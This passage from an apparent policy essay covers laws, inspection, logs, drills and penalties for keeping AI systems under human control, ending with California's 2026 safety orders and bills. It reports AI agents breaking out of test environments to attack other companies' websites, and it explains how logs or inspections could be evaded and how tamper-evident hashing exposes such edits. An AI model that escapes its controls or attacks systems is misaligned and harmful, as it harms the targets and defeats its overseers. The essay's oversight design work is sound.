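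7. When its authority ends, the system must enter a stated safe state within a stated time. If it may lose contact, the authorisation must state which functions continue, and for how long.

Knight Capital's accident in 2012 is a good test of the clause, although its order router followed hand-written rules and a law limited to AI would not have covered it. The authorisation would have named the new version of the router's code. The eighth server was still running the old version, so a separate gateway that checked versions would have blocked its orders when the market opened. Knight lost more than $460 million, about 7 per cent of the value of the shares it bought and sold by mistake. If the gateway had missed the old version, an enforced $2 million position limit would have reduced the loss to roughly $140,000 at the same rate.

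Expiry would not have helped, because Knight's network was working and a permission server would have kept renewing the authorisation. If one authorisation had covered all eight servers, blocking it would also have stopped genuine customers' orders on the seven that worked. A separate authorisation for each server would have avoided that.

The clause would have made much less difference in the case of the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. The drone had no link to an operator, so nobody could have revoked its authority in flight, and it presumably exploded within the area and time that any authorisation to attack the petrol station would have allowed. Under the third item, the officer who sent it would have had to review its navigation failures and check for civilians nearby, but could then have launched it anyway.

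The clause therefore needs an eighth item for systems that nobody can recall: "If no one can revoke the authorisation during operation, the responsible person may grant it only where a failure at any point on the route is unlikely to harm civilians." Under this item, an officer could still have sent the drone across empty land to an isolated fuel depot, but not to a petrol station with people sheltering beside it.

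## Inspection, evidence and penalties

An officer could sign an authorisation for a drone without reading any of the test results, and the signed form would not show this. Enforcing a limit on AI control therefore requires someone outside the organisation who can find out whether the officer read the results and has the power to act if not.

### Review before deployment

The organisation that wants to use or sell an AI system usually reviews it. Armies review their own weapons. Nayak and colleagues note that no state has publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon. Under the EU's AI Act, suppliers of AI for power and water networks can assess their own products.

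California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI models, also relies on what companies write about themselves. It requires developers to produce safety frameworks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law sets no minimum. A company would still comply if it wrote that it does essentially nothing about a risk it considers unimportant, and it could drop a promise by publishing a new policy.

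Two Californian laws of September 2026 provide for outside review of AI. SB 813, also by Senator McNerney, sets up certification for independent organisations that assess AI for safety. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives the state until 1 May 2027 to publish its certification criteria.

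Outside reviewers may still see only what the company shows them. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the American aviation regulator had let Boeing staff do much of the safety assessment. That assessment described flight software that could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time, but the software on the delivered aircraft could move it by 2.5 degrees. A regulator can guard against this by keeping a hash of the software it approved, which is a short code computed from the software file. Any change to the file changes the code, so an inspector can quickly check whether a dam's control system is running the approved version.

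### A scored test of human control

Nayak and colleagues' scoring system would express the result of the review as a number. It applies to cyber weapons that choose their own targets, and the reviewer gives each weapon five marks between 0 and 1. The marks cover how well the state understands the weapon, whether it can predict the targets, whether it can override the weapon, how much time it has to intervene, and whether it can audit the weapon's actions afterwards. A weapon gets 0 for audit if no record of its individual actions survives, and 1 if a body outside the unit can review them.

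score = 0.25 × understanding + 0.25 × prediction + 0.30 × override + 0.10 × time + 0.10 × audit

The pass mark rises with π, the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian:

pass mark = 0.7 × π + 0.3 × (1 − 1/R)

R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm, which the paper sets at 15. The pass mark is 0.875 if π is 85 per cent, and 0.98 for a hospital or a waterworks, where π is 100 per cent.

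None of the 11 real cyber operations in the paper scored above 0.66. A hypothetical, well-governed defensive system scored 0.91, which is not enough for a target that is more than about 90 per cent likely to be civilian.

The real operations would fail the 0.875 standard even if the reviewer raised every mark by 0.2. The imaginary system passes, but lowering every mark by 0.04 would make it fail, and two honest reviewers could easily differ by that much. The weights and the value of R are also choices that no court has adopted. Some of the cases are odd tests of autonomy. In Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against American infrastructure, the hackers worked largely by hand, according to American agencies. The score is useful for finding a system's weakest point, but a pass should not count as permission to use the system, and Nayak and colleagues agree that the score does not certify compliance.

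A proposed treaty clause would make a state responsible for harm its autonomous cyber weapon causes, even if no human chose the target. The state could escape responsibility by showing that the weapon had passed the test and that the harm came from an action outside its programmed limits. This exception is a mistake because the rule should prevent weapons from breaking out of their limits.

### What a log can prove

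Once a system is running, the best evidence is usually its log, but an administrator can edit an ordinary log. In a tamper-evident log, each entry's code also depends on the code before it:

code for entry *n* = hash(entry *n* + code for entry *n* − 1)

Suppose a dam operator approves a gate movement 20 seconds after the request appears, and the water floods a campsite. A manager then edits the log to show a ten-minute review. The edit changes that entry's code and every later one. The manager could recompute them all, so the company must also send the latest code to the regulator, say every ten minutes. After that, nobody can rewrite the earlier entries without the regulator finding a mismatch. The regulator learns nothing about the dam from the codes, which helps with secrecy.

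A good log can show that someone used a particular operator's key to approve a command, when they did so, and what was on the screen. The system has to save the display at the moment of approval, because engineers who reconstruct it later may include a warning that appeared only afterwards. The key is weaker evidence of who approved the command, since a colleague can borrow a card or password.

No log can prove that the operator exercised judgment, because an operator who looked at the screen for four minutes without paying attention leaves the same record as one who studied the river levels. The test with planted mistakes is much better evidence of judgment, though it shows how the operator usually performs and not what happened on the day of the flood.

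A log also omits commands that bypassed it. Inspectors should compare it with a separate record, such as a counter on the gate's motor. If the motor ran 31 times and the log contains 30 approvals, one movement had no authorisation.

Courts can give computer records too much weight. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran post offices, largely on evidence from Horizon, a faulty accounting system. Engineers at its supplier, Fujitsu, could alter branch accounts remotely. An operator accused of carelessly approving an action should therefore be able to have an independent expert examine the whole system and check who else could write to the log.

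### Legal checks while the system runs

Blycha and colleagues propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, a design meant to block breaches of the law as well as record them. A register would link each AI agent to an identified person or company. The agent's permissions would be set out in a legal document that a computer can read, and software would check each action against that document and the current law before the agent could take it. If a regulator lowered the maximum chlorine dose at noon, the software would block a dose at 12:01 that would have been legal at 11:59.

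This should work well for numerical limits, but it is much harder for a rule against "excessive" civilian harm, because someone has to decide what is excessive. A second AI model could decide, but it could also be wrong, and the operator would then have two systems to supervise. Blycha and colleagues list a formal specification, an analysis of possible attacks and practical testing among the work still to do. Lawmakers could start with the register, which would help investigators find the responsible company even if the automatic checks never worked.

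### Unannounced drills

A utility can prepare for a drill if it knows the date. Suppose a water company has five crews, and only three of them can start the pumps by hand before the town runs out of water. If the regulator announces a drill, the company puts one of those three on duty and passes. A surprise drill has a 40 per cent chance of testing a crew that can't start the pumps in time. Four surprise drills on randomly chosen shifts have an 87 per cent chance of testing such a crew at least once (1 − 0.6<sup>4</sup>).

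The US Coast Guard already runs unannounced oil spill drills. Its officers arrive at a terminal, describe an imaginary spill and test whether the operator can carry out its response plan. A regulator could likewise tell a water company to withdraw the AI's authority at one pumping station. A safety officer who knew about the drill would stand by to restore that authority if the crew could not keep the water flowing.

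Surprise drills are less suitable for functions that can't safely be interrupted, even for a minute. Nobody should test a hospital's only power supply this way. The regulator could instead use a simulator, or switch the function off at a site that has a backup.

### Reporting and investigating incidents

Under SB 53, AI developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, as MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* explains. They normally have 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The duty falls on the model's developer, so a water company that uses the model doesn't have to report anything under this law. The Senate's proposed repository of weapon failures would fill a similar reporting gap for the Pentagon.

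Reports are unreliable when the company that caused an accident also holds the evidence. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then pulled towards the kerb, dragging her about six metres. Cruise's report to the federal safety regulator left out the dragging. California's vehicle regulator said Cruise had at first shown it a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

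The footage survived, so people learned what had happened within weeks. A law should let investigators copy the original logs soon after an accident, before the company has decided what to show them. Getting those logs is much harder in war, because an army usually investigates its own strikes. Outsiders know about the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia only from a forensic analysis, which can't show what the drone's crew had considered before launch.

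### Licences and court orders

Losing its permits for driverless cars hurt Cruise far more than the fine did. California suspended them three weeks after the accident, and General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The American nuclear regulator used a similar power in 1987, when it ordered the Peach Bottom power station in Pennsylvania to shut down because its operators had been sleeping on duty. Other power stations could replace Peach Bottom's output, but a city can't do without its only waterworks, so a regulator that can only close the whole waterworks will probably never do it. The regulator needs a narrower power to withdraw permission for AI to run the pumps while the waterworks stays open. This works only if the company can still run the pumps without AI.

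A proposed California ballot initiative would create a form of licensing for AI companies. A commission could issue, change or revoke their annual certification, according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office.

Courts can also stop a particular use of AI. In 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to a federal order that barred it for five years from using facial recognition for security. The Federal Trade Commission had alleged that the software wrongly marked customers as shoplifters. The alleged misuse had lasted about eight years, which shows why court orders are a poor way to stop urgent harm.

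In a more relevant case, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks by its AI agents, including one in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. The pending case may establish how much control existing law requires.

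### Public money

Legislators can refuse to fund government activities they oppose. For years, Congress has barred the Pentagon from spending money on nuclear-armed interceptors for missile defence. The ban is effective because building such a missile requires a large budget that auditors would notice. A funding ban would work less well against autonomy. If a drone already has the cameras and software to choose targets, an engineer may be able to remove the human approval step in an afternoon, and the change would not appear in any budget.

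A government can also put conditions in its contracts. In 2025, the defence company Raytheon and others paid $8.4 million to settle claims that they had failed to meet cybersecurity requirements in Pentagon contracts. A former employee had reported the alleged failures and received a share of the money, which gives other employees a reason to report violations. A contract could similarly require tamper-evident logs and a working way to stop the system. But the government has to want these terms, and in its dispute with Anthropic the Pentagon insisted on removing limits.

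### Companies and their officers

Injured people can sue for damages, and a company can't avoid liability by blaming its software. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements and awarded the passenger about C$800.

Lawmakers could go further and impose strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its AI causes even if it took reasonable care. Blycha and colleagues warn that this could deter companies from using AI if they have no practical way to manage and insure the risk. Some deterrence may be welcome when the AI would control a dam. Damages are of little use against armies, because American law largely protects the government from claims over its combat operations.

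Fines have to be large to change behaviour. Suppose a utility saves £2 million a year by employing too few reviewers, and inspectors catch one such utility in ten each year. A fine below £20 million would leave it better off breaking the rule. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is very small for the companies it covers.

Fines on individual managers can work even when they are smaller than fines on companies. In 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million and later fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure that a supplier was ready. Directors can also be liable for failing to monitor risks. Blycha and colleagues cite *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a 2019 case in which Delaware's highest court let shareholders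 sue the directors of an ice cream company after a fatal listeria outbreak, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. Directors of a water company who never asked how its AI was performing might face a similar claim.

Personal liability is unfair, and probably counterproductive, when it falls on someone who had no power to refuse. An operator with 58 seconds for each recommendation will miss things, whatever the punishment. The law should penalize the manager who set the workload. One of the California bills of December 2026 would go further by creating criminal penalties for developers whose systems escape human control, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026).

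### Checking another country's weapons

None of these penalties helps much between states, because inspectors from one country can rarely establish how another's weapons work. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares this problem to inspection under nuclear treaties. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads.

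Autonomy gives off nothing that an inspector can measure. The same drone may wait for an operator's approval or attack by itself, depending on one software setting. Its owner could show inspectors the first setting and switch to the second after they leave. Even with full access to a trained model, experts can't reliably predict everything it will do. Fujimoto and Benz hope that research into the inner workings of neural networks will help, but they don't think its methods are good enough yet to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

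Inspectors can learn a little from hardware. A drone with no radio receiver can't receive approval after launch, so it must either attack targets that someone chose beforehand or choose its own. But a receiver doesn't prove that a person approves each attack, because the drone's software may not use it.

Fujimoto and Benz suggest that the time may not be right for agreed limits and point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation. For example, countries could tell each other about their military AI research. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre have proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on a 1972 accord that helped American and Soviet warships avoid dangerous encounters. Such measures can prevent a malfunction from starting a war, but they don't reveal whether countries have kept their commitments.

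Tamper-evident logs might help show whether a human chose the target. In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep a record of each attack by a remotely operated weapon and deposit its hash with an international body. The hash would reveal no military secrets. If another country later alleged that a machine had chosen the target, the army could open that one record and show that it had existed, unchanged, since the day of the strike. An army could still record a meaningless click as approval. It could also refuse to open the record, but that would look suspicious, and it couldn't invent a convincing record after the accusation.

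### Secrecy and emergencies

Companies and armies often have good reasons to keep evidence secret. For example, a public log of a power grid's weak points would help an attacker. The usual answer is to let a few trusted people see everything, but they also need to be able to warn others. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* describes a 2025 version of that bill, which listed when an AI auditor could disclose a client's information, such as in response to a subpoena or a regulator's official inquiry. A regulator can only inquire about a problem it suspects, so auditors should also have a duty to report serious dangers without being asked.

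Emergency waivers can remove evidence as well as legal limits. An army under attack may have no time to approve each shot, but a computer can still log it in a few milliseconds. A waiver should therefore suspend the need for approval but keep the logging, so that investigators can check afterwards whether there was an emergency.

### Montana's right to compute

In Montana, the obstacle is the state's right to compute. Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) requires any limit on private computing to be "demonstrably necessary" and narrowly tailored. Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* adds that the limit must serve an interest that the government can't achieve through less restrictive means.

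Suppose a city required a person to approve every command that AI gives to a private water company's pumps. The company could argue that fixed limits and an off switch would protect the public just as well with less interference, and it might win. Because of the word "demonstrably", the city would also need evidence of the danger, and it might not have any until after an accident. A rule that required only a tested off switch for AI that controls chlorine doses would have a much better chance of being upheld.

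In this respect the law pushes cities towards better rules, because a good limit names specific functions anyway. But it protects only private use, so a city could still restrict the AI in its own waterworks. Federal rules would override it, and Montana's legislature could later pass an exception. Its main effect may be to discourage cities that can't afford a lawsuit from setting limits. Other states may follow Montana. Gizmodo's *Right-to-compute laws are spreading across the US as electricity bills skyrocket* reports similar bills in New Hampshire, Ohio and South Dakota, and one in Idaho that failed in committee.

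### California's order and the December bills

On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California state agencies to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, including a "kill switch" for the most advanced models. An independent organisation would keep verifying that the switch worked. The order itself imposed no duty on any company. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement. *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules* (Kuang, 2026) attributes the change to public alarm after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other companies' websites.

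The recommendations released on 18 November would require companies to have verified procedures for shutting down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would also set minimum safety standards and could cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

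California legislators introduced bills along these lines on 7 December. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would let the Office of Emergency Services suspend a model's training, use or release. State-assigned evaluators would oversee large developers, which avoids the conflict of interest that arises when a company chooses its own auditor. Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would require monthly reports on how developers divide their computing power among safety, research and customers. It would also let the same office limit the computing power they use to develop more advanced AI.

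Both bills are still only proposals. According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, the legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027. A draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, could block parts of both bills, because it would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Nobody had introduced it in Congress by early December. The draft would be less likely to override a state rule on how a water company uses AI, since such a rule doesn't regulate model development.

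The bills target companies that build AI, but they could also disrupt services that use it. Before suspending a model, the Office of Emergency Services would need to know which services depend on it and how long each needs to switch over. The office is well placed to find out because existing law already requires it to analyse threats from generative AI to the state's critical infrastructure, as CalMatters' *SB 69* (2025) notes. A suspension order would not affect copies that people had already downloaded to their own computers, so a copy run by a utility would still have to be stopped separately.
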